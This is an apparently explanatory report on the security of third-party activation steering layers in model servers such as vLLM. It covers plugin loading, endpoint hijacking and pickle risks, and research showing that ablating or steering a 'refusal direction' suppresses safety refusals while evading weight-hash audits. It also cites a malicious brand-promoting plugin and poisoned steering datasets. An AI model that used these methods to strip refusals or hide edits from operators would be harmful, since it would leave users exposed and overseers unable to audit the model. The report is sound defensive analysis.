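# Security and Governance of Third-Party Activation Steering Layers in AI Model Serving

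## What is an activation steering layer, and where does it sit in a model server?

An activation steering layer is a software component that changes how a language model behaves while the model is running. It edits the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word, or the scores from which the server picks the next word, and leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. A company might install one to make a chatbot answer in French or keep to a required format without retraining the model. Researchers use the same technique to study how models represent concepts like honesty and harm.

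"Layer" has two meanings here. A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, is a stack of layers, each of which performs one step of computation. A steering layer is an addition to the software around that stack, and it usually acts on the computation inside the stack.

The steering layer may come from an outside vendor, so several parties can contribute to a single answer. The model developer trains the model and releases or licenses its weights. The vendor supplies all or part of the steering layer. The operator runs the machines and decides what to install on them. The deployer builds a product on the operator's service, and the end user types the question. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a hospital that runs an open model for its own staff is both operator and deployer. The division matters because the developer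 normally tests the model without the vendor's layer, while the end user gets the output of the two together.

### From request to answer

The inference stack is the chain of programs between the user's message and the model's answer. The serving engine, at the centre of the stack, runs a model for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are open-source examples. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request's path through vLLM's code as of August 2025, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the processes that handle requests.

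The request usually arrives first at a gateway, a server that checks who is asking and forwards the message to a suitable machine. A gateway handles plain text, so code installed there can reword the question, add instructions or send the request to a different model. The vLLM project offers a router that can send one question to several models, have a judge model compare the replies, and merge them into the answer the user reads.

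A chat template first wraps the message in markers that separate the user's words from the system's instructions. Inside the engine, an API server process then turns the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with. Both steps depend on files that the operator may have taken from someone else. SGLang, for example, has start-up options for the tokenizer's location and a custom chat template. An extra sentence in the template would be inserted into every conversation.

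The engine core then schedules the work. It processes all of a prompt's tokens in one pass (prefill), then produces the answer token by token (decode), reusing stored results from earlier tokens. To save time, it packs many users' tokens into one long sequence and runs them together. This complicates steering because an edit meant for one user must apply only to that user's tokens, and an error in tracking them would steer another user's answer. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), an interpretability plugin from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads the engine's record of where each request begins and ends and applies the edit to that slice.

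Stored results raise a similar problem. vLLM can reuse its computation when two prompts start with the same text, which it detects by comparing a hash of the tokens and some optional details. Gordic lists the identifier of an adapter (a small add-on to the weights) among those details, but not a steering vector. A plugin that steers during prefill therefore has to manage the reuse itself, or an unsteered request could reuse steered results.

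The GPU workers come next. They load the weights and run the model. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) describes this computation as a chain in which an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a series of blocks transforms the vectors in turn, and a readout step converts the last result into scores. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The vLLM project calculates that saving the activations of just four layers for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes 268 megabytes, which helps explain why operators do not routinely keep them.

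Each transformer layer adds to a running vector and passes it on. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. With x for its value at the start of a layer, the layer computes, leaving out some technical detail,

x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. The additions are what make steering easy. A vector that outside code adds to the stream at layer 14 is part of the sum that layer 15 reads, and layer 16 after it.

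Outside code can enter the model's computation through a hook, a function attached to a point in the computation that can read or change the values passing through. In SGLang, an operator can attach hooks through the server's settings. According to SGLang's documentation, the engine attaches them once, when it loads the model, and they then run on every pass. vLLM had no built-in way to change activations, so IBM researchers wrote a plugin that runs as part of the engine. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive programming, which saves internal values for later analysis, from active programming, which changes those values and therefore the answer. A steering configuration in their system consists of a method, a coefficient, a list of layers and the path to a vector file. Outside code can also enter SGLang through a setting that lets the engine run custom model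 code from a public repository.

After the last layer, the engine uses the final vector to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and a higher one makes a token more likely to come next. Code that changes these scores is called a logit processor. In one routine use, a grammar library restricts the answer to "Positive" or "Negative" by setting the score of every other continuation to minus infinity. In vLLM, the libraries that do this are third-party code. A logit processor can also dictate the reply. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* includes a test processor that forces the model to answer "Hello world!".

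Sampling comes last. The engine turns the logits into probabilities, draws a token according to settings such as temperature (which controls how random the choice is), appends it to the text and starts the next round. When it reaches a stopping condition, it converts the tokens back into text, cuts the text off at any stop phrase, and returns it through the API server and the gateway, where code can still change the wording. According to its PyPI page, the *vLLM-Lens* plugin also intercepts the response on its way out, to attach the activations the client requested.

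A steering layer in the strict sense acts at two of these points, the activations and the logits, but an operator investigating an odd answer has to consider every point.

### The arithmetic of steering

The commonest recipe for a steering vector needs only two sets of example texts. One set, x⁺, shows the wanted feature and the other, x⁻, lacks it. To obtain a vector for bullet points, one could take twenty prompts that end in an instruction to use bullet points, and the same twenty without the instruction. The next step is to run both sets through the model, record the activation h at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

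v = mean h(x⁺) − mean h(x⁻)

Researchers call this the difference in means. Whatever the two sets have in common largely cancels, and v keeps what separates them. While the model runs, the steering layer then replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength.

For example, suppose each activation in a toy model consists of three numbers. The average activation is (1, 1.5, 2) over the texts with the feature and (1, 1, 1) over the others, so v = (0, 0.5, 1). If a new activation is h = (2, 1, 0) and the strength is α = 2, the edit adds (0, 1, 2), and the result is h′ = (2, 2, 2). With α = −2, the result would be (2, 0, −2), which pushes the model away from the feature.

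A related edit removes a direction instead of adding it. Let v̂ be v scaled to length 1. Directional ablation computes

h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂

and so deletes whatever part of h lies along v. In the toy model h = (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0.8, −0.4), which has no component left along v. Addition pushes every activation by the same amount. The size of an ablation depends on how much of the feature was there to begin with.

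These formulas don't specify which model layers and tokens to edit, and practice varies. Beaglehole and colleagues add a separate vector at every layer. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, steer at one layer and, in their main experiments, only during prefill. The strength has no common scale either. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 on Llama-3-8B, with vectors of length 1 in both cases. An operator can therefore tell little about what a vector file will do without knowing its layer, its strength and the exact model it belongs to. For the same reason, a steering layer includes the settings and the code as well as the vector.

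### The refusal direction

Chat models learn in training to decline harmful requests, and the security interest in steering comes largely from the finding that a single direction in a model's activations mediates these refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and for each template token after the user's instruction. They then chose the vector that worked best on a separate validation set.

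Ablating the vector at every layer and every token made the models answer many of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had previously refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Anyone who can edit activations can therefore use the vector to make a model refuse more or less often.

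Researchers measure the effect of such an edit by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attempts in which the attacker succeeds, usually by getting the model to answer a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues reported ASR on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test suite. For the open model Qwen 7B, removing the direction gave an ASR of 79.2%, compared with 7.0% for the same requests without the edit. For Llama-2 7B, the edit gave an ASR of 22.6% with the model's standard system prompt and 79.9% without it, so the measured effect of the same edit can depend heavily on the system prompt.

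The papers also use different judges. Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier for these figures. Aidakhmetov and colleagues use a majority vote of three language models, which are instructed to count incoherent answers as safe. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) uses a single model, which agreed with human raters 85% of the time on a sample of 750 outputs. An attack success rate (ASR) is most informative when compared with the unsteered baseline from the same experiment, and comparisons between papers are rough at best.

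There is also a trap in the signs. The convention from here on is that the refusal direction r points from harmless to harmful:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Moving along r (positive α) raises refusal, and moving against it (negative α) lowers refusal. Arditi and colleagues use this sign, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) keeps it, although there the averages come from refused and non-refused prompts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues turn the arrow round and define an "anti-refusal" direction, so that adding it suppresses refusal. Their results need a change of sign before anyone compares them with the others. A vector with a cosine similarity of +0.3 to their direction has −0.3 to r. (Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposites.)

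Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple a picture of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and cones in which every direction controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 test sets that cover different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, to answer a question with missing information, or to do something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions had typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing innocent ones. The choice of direction mostly changed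 how the model refused, for example with a policy statement or a request for clarification.

An operator who compares a vendor's steering vector with one known refusal direction and finds no overlap has ruled out only that direction.

Recognising harm and refusing are also separate inside a model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each, and that the harm signal could survive a jailbreak that suppressed refusal. *HARC* (2026) also finds the two separable, while the model processes the prompt and while it writes its response. A steered model may therefore still recognise a request as harmful while answering it.

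How well the single-direction edit works depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed one direction from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and refusal on the test set fell from 25% to zero while the model's moral judgements hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, behaved less simply: its own reasoning could argue it into a refusal or out of one. That does not protect it from steering. Marbut and colleagues subtracted a single vector in GPT-OSS-20B and two other mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They reached ASRs of 65% to 95% across the three models and three different system prompts. Nor has time solved the problem, since newer open models did not uniformly resist the removal of refusal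 along a direction, as Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

The 2024 result therefore holds up better as a way to suppress refusal than as an explanation of it. Refusal has more internal structure than a single direction in the model's activations, but intervening on one direction is still enough to suppress it in many open models.

### Prompts, fine-tuning, adapters and weight hashes

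Steering is one of several ways to adapt a finished model, and the others leave different traces.

| Method | What it changes | What the supplier delivers | Original weight files |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text before the user's message | Text | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | A new set of weight files | Replaced |
| Adapter | The effect of chosen weights, through small extra matrices | A separate adapter file | Unchanged unless someone merges the adapter into them |
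| Steering layer | Activations or logits during serving | A vector, settings and code | Unchanged |

A system prompt is the easiest of these to inspect. The deployer or operator places its instructions ahead of the user's message, and the model processes them as ordinary tokens, so anyone with access to the full input can read them. The model may also fail to follow them. A steering vector adds no words to the input, so the model has no instruction to follow or ignore.

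Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and produces different weights. An adapter, usually a LoRA, achieves something similar with fewer resources. It adds a pair of small matrices to some of the model's large ones and stores them in a separate file. These methods can be combined with steering. For example, a sample request on the PyPI page for vLLM-Lens includes both a steering vector and the path of a LoRA adapter.

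Operators often confirm that they are running the right model by checking a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file does. SGLang has an option that compares the model's files with a list of published checksums. This check can detect a corrupted download, a swapped model or fine-tuning, but it cannot detect steering, which leaves the weight files on disk unchanged and edits numbers in GPU memory that are computed during each request. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that their own attack gets past audits of the weights for this reason.

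Arditi and colleagues provide an unusually clean illustration. They show that ablating the refusal direction during serving is mathematically equivalent to a one-off change in the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, with r̂ for r scaled to length 1, the change is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The altered model behaves just like the steered one, including how rarely it refuses. Altering the model changes the hashes of its weight files, so a routine check detects the change, whereas steering leaves every hash the same.

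An operator could also hash the steering file to check that nobody has replaced it since the last review, but there may be no file to hash. vLLM-Lens accepts steering vectors as part of an individual request, and the system of Ko and colleagues lets a request override the vector, strength and layers set in the configuration. In those cases, the vector or settings that changed the answer may never have been on the server's disk.

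## Who supplies these layers, and what can they reach once installed?

Vendors supply steering as a hosted service, a plugin for the serving engine, a file containing a finished vector, or a set of example texts from which the operator computes a vector. The form largely determines what the vendor can reach. A hosted service receives every message its customers send but runs nothing on their machines, while a plugin runs inside the operator's server.

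| Form | What the customer receives | Where the vendor's code runs | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Steered answers | On the vendor's machines | The customer trusts the vendor with its data and with the choice of model and edits. The vendor trusts customers not to misuse the controls. |
| Engine plugin | A software package | Inside the operator's serving engine | The operator trusts the vendor's code, including every update. |
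| Vector file | A list of numbers, sometimes in a format that can also carry code | Nowhere, unless the format allows it | The operator trusts the vendor's description of what the vector does. |
| Shared dataset | Example texts | Nowhere | The operator trusts whoever wrote the texts. |

The end user depends on all of these judgements and may not know that a steering layer exists.

### Hosted steering services

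Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside AI models, launched its Ember service on 23 December 2024. Customers sent prompts to one of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B, and could adjust "features" while the model answered. Goodfire found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into interpretable patterns, such as conciseness. A mode called Auto Steer could choose which features to adjust, and how strongly, from a short written prompt.

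Goodfire was the vendor and also ran the model and applied the edits, so customers couldn't directly check that it had made only the edits they requested.

Goodfire also had to trust its customers, since a control that makes a model refuse more can usually make it refuse less. In one of its demonstrations, the system resisted jailbreaks by turning up the model's refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak pattern. Goodfire says that before the release it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features, and Goodfire assessed each request.

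Removing features works only while customers have to choose from the vendor's menu. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can compute a refusal direction from a few hundred prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. Removing features was not enough on Ember either. Goodfire's examples of the kinds of feature it removed do not include refusal, which the jailbreak demonstration needed. The input and output filters therefore had to catch any misuse that the remaining features allowed, and Goodfire gives no figures for how well they did.

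Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice at the top of *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. Anyone who had built a product on Ember at its launch had about fourteen months before needing a replacement.

CTGT, a start-up, launched a service called Mentat on 9 December 2025. The launch post, by Cyril (2025) in *Launch HN*, presented it as an API that controls a model's behaviour through "feature-level intervention and graph-based verification". A Hacker News reader was puzzled that CTGT offered this for closed models like Claude, whose activations an outside company cannot edit. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla (2025) in *Launch HN*, explained that the verification half needs no access to the weights. It breaks a customer's policy documents into items such as tone, forbidden words and key phrases, arranges them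 in a graph, and uses the graph to determine which policies apply to a piece of text. Another reader asked what "applying" a policy then involved, and whether it meant adding to the prompt, but got no answer.

A product sold as runtime steering may edit activations on one model and only check text on another. Buyers need to ask which it does on their model, because editing activations and checking text require very different access.

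When another reader objected to sending data to an unknown vendor, cgorlla replied that customers require CTGT to install the software on their own premises, so no data leaves their environment. This removes one risk but adds another, because the vendor's code runs on the customer's machines. A hosted service installed this way raises much the same questions as a plugin.

### Plugins, vector files and shared texts

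Of the three engine plugins considered here, IBM's vLLM Hook and the AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens are mainly toolkits for which the user supplies the vector. EasySteer, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built on vLLM, also includes ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, reasoning, factual knowledge, sentiment and personality. Its code lists the layer names used in different model families and automatically wraps those layers when the engine loads a model.

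Demonstrations by Xu and colleagues illustrate how much a vector can change a model's output without malicious code. One steered model answers Paris when asked for the capital of the UK. Another, asked to comfort Alice after her dog has died, calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". The researchers meant these as evidence of control, but a mislabelled vector would produce the same outputs for an operator who wanted something else.

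People also share vectors as separate files. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, hosts a set of "control vectors" for creative writing, made for llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. Each vector pushes the model towards one end of an axis, such as the one from explicit to descriptive storytelling. The creator also published the prompts behind the vectors, so a cautious user could use them to recompute the vectors. According to the instructions, two vectors from opposite ends of an axis cancel out, and users may have to lower the strengths when they combine several. A supplier who tests each file separately may therefore still not know what a customer's combination will do.

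The format of a steering file matters as much as the numbers in it. The writing vectors use GGUF, a format for storing tensors (arrays of numbers) and their labels. Many Python programs instead use pickle, a general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program before any steering takes place.

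An operator who does not want to install a third party's vector can train one from a third party's texts instead. *Basic usage*, a guide to the open-source library steering-vectors, describes a short procedure for this. The operator lists pairs of sentences, such as one naming London as the capital of England and another naming Beijing, and passes the list to a training function, which returns a vector. The operator then knows exactly how the vector was made, but still has to check the texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that small changes to them can plant an anti-refusal effect in the vector.

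### Why operators want steering, and who is known to use it

Ko and colleagues argue that taking a faulty deployed model out of service to retrain it would be catastrophic for the applications that depend on it. With a steering plugin, the provider can patch the model while it keeps running. The same plugin can also monitor the model, for example to detect a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model reads) or to estimate whether an answer is invented.

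Goodfire argued that steering would help businesses because developers could set how concise a model is, rather than just prompting it to be concise. A company with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. It could also make the edits conditional, so that a customer service agent offers bigger discounts when the model detects anger. Goodfire acknowledged that steering cannot give a model new knowledge and recommended fine-tuning for that.

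Speed is less of an obstacle to steering than it was. Xu and colleagues tested the EasySteer framework on a single GPU, steering a 1.5-billion-parameter model at all 28 layers. With many requests running at once, steering reduced tokens per second by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. Two older frameworks, pyreft and repeng, were 10.8 and 22.3 times slower than EasySteer on the long answers. Steering can also save money by shortening output. Xu and colleagues report that a vector against "overthinking" shortened a model's output by 40% and improved its accuracy.

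There is much less evidence of use in production. In an account dated October 2025, Goodfire described production work with Rakuten, a Japanese company that was one of Ember's early partners. That work used probes, small classifiers that read activations, to find personal data in text, but the probes did not steer the model.

CTGT said that Fortune 500 companies had used its technology but did not name them. The case cgorlla described in most detail involved an insurance technology company that used Claude to produce industry codes, which insurers use to assess the risk of a person's occupation. Claude produced a real code that passed Amazon's guardrails but was not valid for the year of the claim, and CTGT's policy engine caught the error. Since the model was Claude, the part of the product that checks text must have caught it.

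Neither case shows a commercial model running in production with a vendor's steering vector. Xu and colleagues call their vectors production-ready based on benchmarks and worked examples. Companies have little reason to disclose that they use such vectors, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. Because there are few reports from operators, most of what follows concerns what these layers could do.

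### How vLLM finds and runs a plugin

vLLM is the engine on which all three plugins run, and its developers have documented how it loads outside code. vLLM's *Plugin System* describes a procedure that relies on entry points, the standard way for one Python package to offer a function to others.

1. The vendor adds an entry point to its package. This consists of a group, such as `vllm.general_plugins`, a name for the plugin, and the location of a function.
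2. The operator installs the package. Python's tools record the entry point along with the code. The operator does not have to change any vLLM setting.
3. When the server starts, vLLM creates several processes, including at least one worker for the GPUs. Every one of them looks for installed packages with an entry point in the general group.
4. vLLM compares the names it finds with an environment variable called `VLLM_PLUGINS`. If the operator has set it, only the plugins it names are loaded. If not, vLLM loads every plugin it has found.
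5. The process runs the plugin's function. This can happen several times in one process, so vLLM asks developers to write functions that tolerate repeated calls.

Once loaded, the plugin runs as part of the engine. vLLM doesn't sandbox it, so it has the engine's permissions and can read users' prompts, change the model in memory, open the engine's files and use the engine's network connections.

By default, installing a plugin also enables it. According to PyPI, vLLM-Lens registers as a general plugin on installation. If a researcher adds it to a Python environment that a production server shares, the server will load it at the next restart. A plugin installed as a dependency of another package registers in the same way, so the operator may never have chosen it.

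Setting `VLLM_PLUGINS` closes most of this gap, but it lists approved plugins only by name. It does not record who published a plugin or which version the operator reviewed, so vLLM will also load an update to an approved plugin or a different package that uses an approved name.

vLLM's developers created general plugins mainly so that people could add new model architectures, and their example does just that. Steering tools use the same route for a different purpose. Another group, platform plugins, exists to support new kinds of hardware and reaches at least as far. A platform plugin can change the engine's configuration early in start-up and specify the worker class that runs the model. A package described as a hardware driver could therefore steer the model, and an operator who reviewed only packages described as steering tools would miss it.

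The surrounding system offers little further protection because its designers assumed that whatever runs inside it is trustworthy. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, says that traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment is insecure by default. The underlying PyTorch software sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections without checks. The guide therefore tells operators to put these machines on an isolated network, but a plugin already runs inside that network. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without verifying them, and some of those files are in formats that can execute code. A malicious plugin could leave such a file there to run after the operator had removed the plugin.

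### Plugins that add or replace web addresses

vLLM is stricter about endpoint plugins, which add new web addresses, or routes, to the API server. It loads none of them unless `VLLM_PLUGINS` names them, and then only in the process that receives requests from outside. Its developers chose the stricter rule because these plugins add a surface that people can reach over the network.

vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins* sets out how one starts. Before the engine exists, vLLM calls the plugin's `attach_router` function, which registers its routes. Once the engine is running, vLLM calls `init_state` and hands the plugin an engine client, the object through which the server's own routes reach the model. The plugin keeps this client and uses it when requests arrive. Through it, the plugin can call methods on the engine's workers.

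Naming the plugin is the operator's main safeguard, but it does not limit which routes the plugin registers. vLLM does not check for conflicts, so if a plugin registers a route that the server already uses, the later registration takes precedence. A plugin that registered `/v1/chat/completions`, the standard route for chat requests, could pass each message to the model as usual, alter the wording of the answer, and return it in the normal format. Neither the customer nor the operator would get an error. vLLM's developers advise operators who need certainty to inspect the list of active routes after start-up, and tell them to treat endpoint plugins as part of the server's "trusted code base".

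The server's API key protects only routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. vLLM encourages vendors to put new routes under a separate prefix, such as `/plugins/`, to avoid collisions with its own routes, but the key does not protect that prefix. Unless the vendor has added its own authentication, anyone who can reach the server can use those routes. In a steering plugin, one of them could change the steering vector.

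Some products need both a web endpoint and new behaviour inside the engine. vLLM recommends that vendors put both in a single package with two entry points, one in the endpoint group and one in the general group. The engine code then comes under the looser rule for general plugins, and vLLM's developers warn that approving the endpoint does not by itself restrict that code. An operator who reviews only the endpoint therefore misses the code that can edit activations.

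### A configuration file and the code that reads it

vLLM Hook separates its settings from its code more clearly than most steering tools, and so it is a good place to see what an operator can learn from the settings. Ko and colleagues print a complete configuration file in JSON, a plain-text format. It names a model, IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, and lists 41 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, each by its layer and number. A last entry specifies that the plugin should record data only for the final token of the prompt. A reviewer with no knowledge of Python could work out in a few minutes which parts of which model this file concerns.

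Most of a steering configuration is easy to read, except for the vector. The file gives only a path to the vector, which is stored as numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

The part that acts is the worker, a Python class that vLLM inserts into its GPU worker at start-up. In Ko and colleagues' example, the class accesses the engine's model runner, wraps the function that prepares each batch of inputs, goes through every named module in the model and attaches a hook to each attention module. It then copies out data for the requests that specify it. A steering worker has the same access and also changes the values.

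The configuration limits the worker only because the worker's code reads and follows it. vLLM does not check that the worker's behavior matches its configuration. A worker could edit layer 20 when its settings list layer 14, or store data from every request when they list only one. Ruling this out requires reading the Python code or measuring what the plugin does.

Listing the hooks on a running model may not reveal steering either. By default, version 1 of the vLLM Hook plugin builds its steering operation into the engine's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays to save time. It uses ordinary PyTorch hooks only when the engine runs without these graphs.

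Ko and colleagues hope that developers will share configuration files, and sharing only these files would be fairly safe. But a new method usually needs new worker code too, and the project encourages contributors to write it. To install IBM's *vLLM.hook* as instructed, users also copy the whole repository and install it in pip's editable mode. Python then runs the code directly from the copied folder, so fetching the latest changes from GitHub changes what the engine will run at its next start, without a separate installation step at which someone might review the code.

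### An audit of eight steering libraries

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, report a security audit of eight open-source steering libraries and formats. They found no digital signatures and no integrity checks in any of them, so a user has no built-in way to tell whether a file comes from its supposed author or has changed since. All eight can read and write the residual stream at any layer, and none limits the strength of an edit. Nor did the researchers find any monitoring that would raise an alarm if a vector began to behave oddly. The libraries differ on two points:

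| Library | File format | Can code run on loading? | Access to the file system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle (.pt) | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle or cloudpickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | No | No |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch .pt | No | Yes |
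| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |

The last row refers to an older IBM library. vLLM Hook was not part of the audit.

Some of these entries look doubtful. Yan and colleagues write that the four pickle-based libraries allow code to run on loading, but their table lists pickle as a format for only three of the four libraries they mark. The fourth, EasySteer, is listed with GGUF and JSON. They leave rotalabs-steer unmarked, although it uses .pt files, which they class as pickle for steering-vectors. The count of four may be right, but their table does not establish it.

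*Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector* confirms the findings on access and strength for the steering-vectors library. The code attaches a hook to whichever layers the vector specifies and multiplies the vector by any number the caller supplies. The caller can also pass in a function that computes a different edit for each activation. But the class that represents a vector has no function for saving or loading one, so the danger of pickle comes from how users choose to store their vectors, and they can avoid it by choosing a safer format.

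Yan and colleagues' entry on signatures for vLLM-Lens needs a qualification. The PyPI page for version 1.1.0 gives a SHA-256 hash for each file and a signed attestation linking it to a particular commit and build process in the AI Security Institute's GitHub repository, so an operator can check where the plugin's code came from. The package's signature does not cover the steering vectors, which clients send inside individual requests. The entry is correct if they meant the vectors, as they probably did. In that case, their code-execution mark is more worrying than it looks, because if the server unpacks pickle data from a request, any client allowed to steer the model could also run a program on the server.

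The audit's findings also vary in importance. Access to every layer is nearly inherent to steering, and a library without it would be of little use to researchers. No single limit on steering strength would work for every model, because strength has no common scale across models. The missing signatures and the use of pickle are weaknesses with well-known remedies. As llama.cpp's entry shows, a steering system can work without code execution or file access. An attacker could still use a vector to change what the model says, but would have a harder time using it to steal the operator's passwords.

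Yan and colleagues did the audit to motivate an attack, a malicious plugin that promotes chosen brands while working as advertised, so they had some reason to look for gaps. Their main finding is still easy to believe, because most of these libraries began as research tools whose users made their own vectors and had no outside supplier to distrust.

### When the engine ignores a refusal

All of this assumes that the engine applies the operator's settings. In March 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-27893, in which the engine failed to apply a setting that operators rely on to keep outside code out of it. The flaw involved model repositories, not steering plugins.

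Some models come with their own Python code as well as weights. An operator who does not want to run that code can start vLLM with the option `--trust-remote-code=False`. According to *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, two files in vLLM overrode this setting. The files, one for a Nemotron vision-language model and one for Kimi K2.5, always passed `True` when loading a component of the model. An attacker could publish a malicious repository for either model type, and an operator who loaded it would run the attacker's code even with the option set to `False`.

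NVD's *CVE-2026-27893 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as a protection mechanism failure. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0. OSV lists fifteen affected releases and rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. The attack required the operator to load the attacker's repository, which a careful organisation with a short list of approved models might never do.

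It was also the third flaw of this kind within a few months. GitLab's advisory database describes an earlier one, CVE-2025-66448, in which a harmless-looking repository could point to a second repository containing malicious code. vLLM fetched and ran that code even if the caller had set the option to false. Another flaw, which Nixpkgs Security Tracker lists as fixed in version 0.14.0, let code from a model repository run at server start-up because vLLM did not check the option. Both fixes were in place when the third flaw came to light, but they covered other code paths, so an operator who upgraded to 0.14.0 for safety still had an engine that could ignore the setting.

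`VLLM_PLUGINS` is also a setting that vLLM's own code has to apply wherever it loads a plugin. It doesn't restrict what an approved plugin does once it is running. The plugin is ordinary Python code, so it can import any other package on the machine, including one that the operator deliberately left out of `VLLM_PLUGINS`.

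## Can well-meant steering weaken a model's refusals?

A steering plugin can weaken a model's refusals even when the vendor is honest, the plugin edits only the layers it lists, and the vector has the effect its label describes. An operator can therefore review the plugin's code thoroughly and still end up with a model that answers harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers have found this side effect in several families of open models. The increase in attack success rate ranges from one or two percentage points to more than fifty, depending on the model, the vector, its strength and the wording of the request.

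Most of the evidence comes from four papers. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors that a developer might use to make a chatbot more useful. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared five ways of making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards nine traits, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) steered them in random directions. All but *The Rogue Scalpel* also tested the steered models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

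| Study | Main models | Purpose of the steering | Harmful requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B | Fewer needless refusals; JSON output | 400 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier |
| Goyal and Daumé | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B | Fewer needless refusals; answers that follow a supplied text | JailbreakBench, plain and with 25 jailbreaks | Llama Guard 2 |
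| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B | Nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness | 100 from JailbreakBench, plain and with two jailbreaks | GPT-4o-mini |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B | None (random directions), or one of 1,000 interpretable features | 100 from JailbreakBench | Qwen3-8B |

### Vectors for fewer refusals and for JSON

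Xiong and colleagues assumed that the developer applies one fixed vector to every request and that an attacker can only send prompts. An operator who installs a vendor's vector is in much the same position as that developer.

The compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. It is the direction that best separated the two kinds of opening. The JSON vector came from comparing the activations for requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON.

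Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut needless refusals from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B and from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on all three models, for example from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B. But when the researchers entered HarmBench's harmful requests undisguised, the compliance vector raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%, although its purpose was unrelated to refusals.

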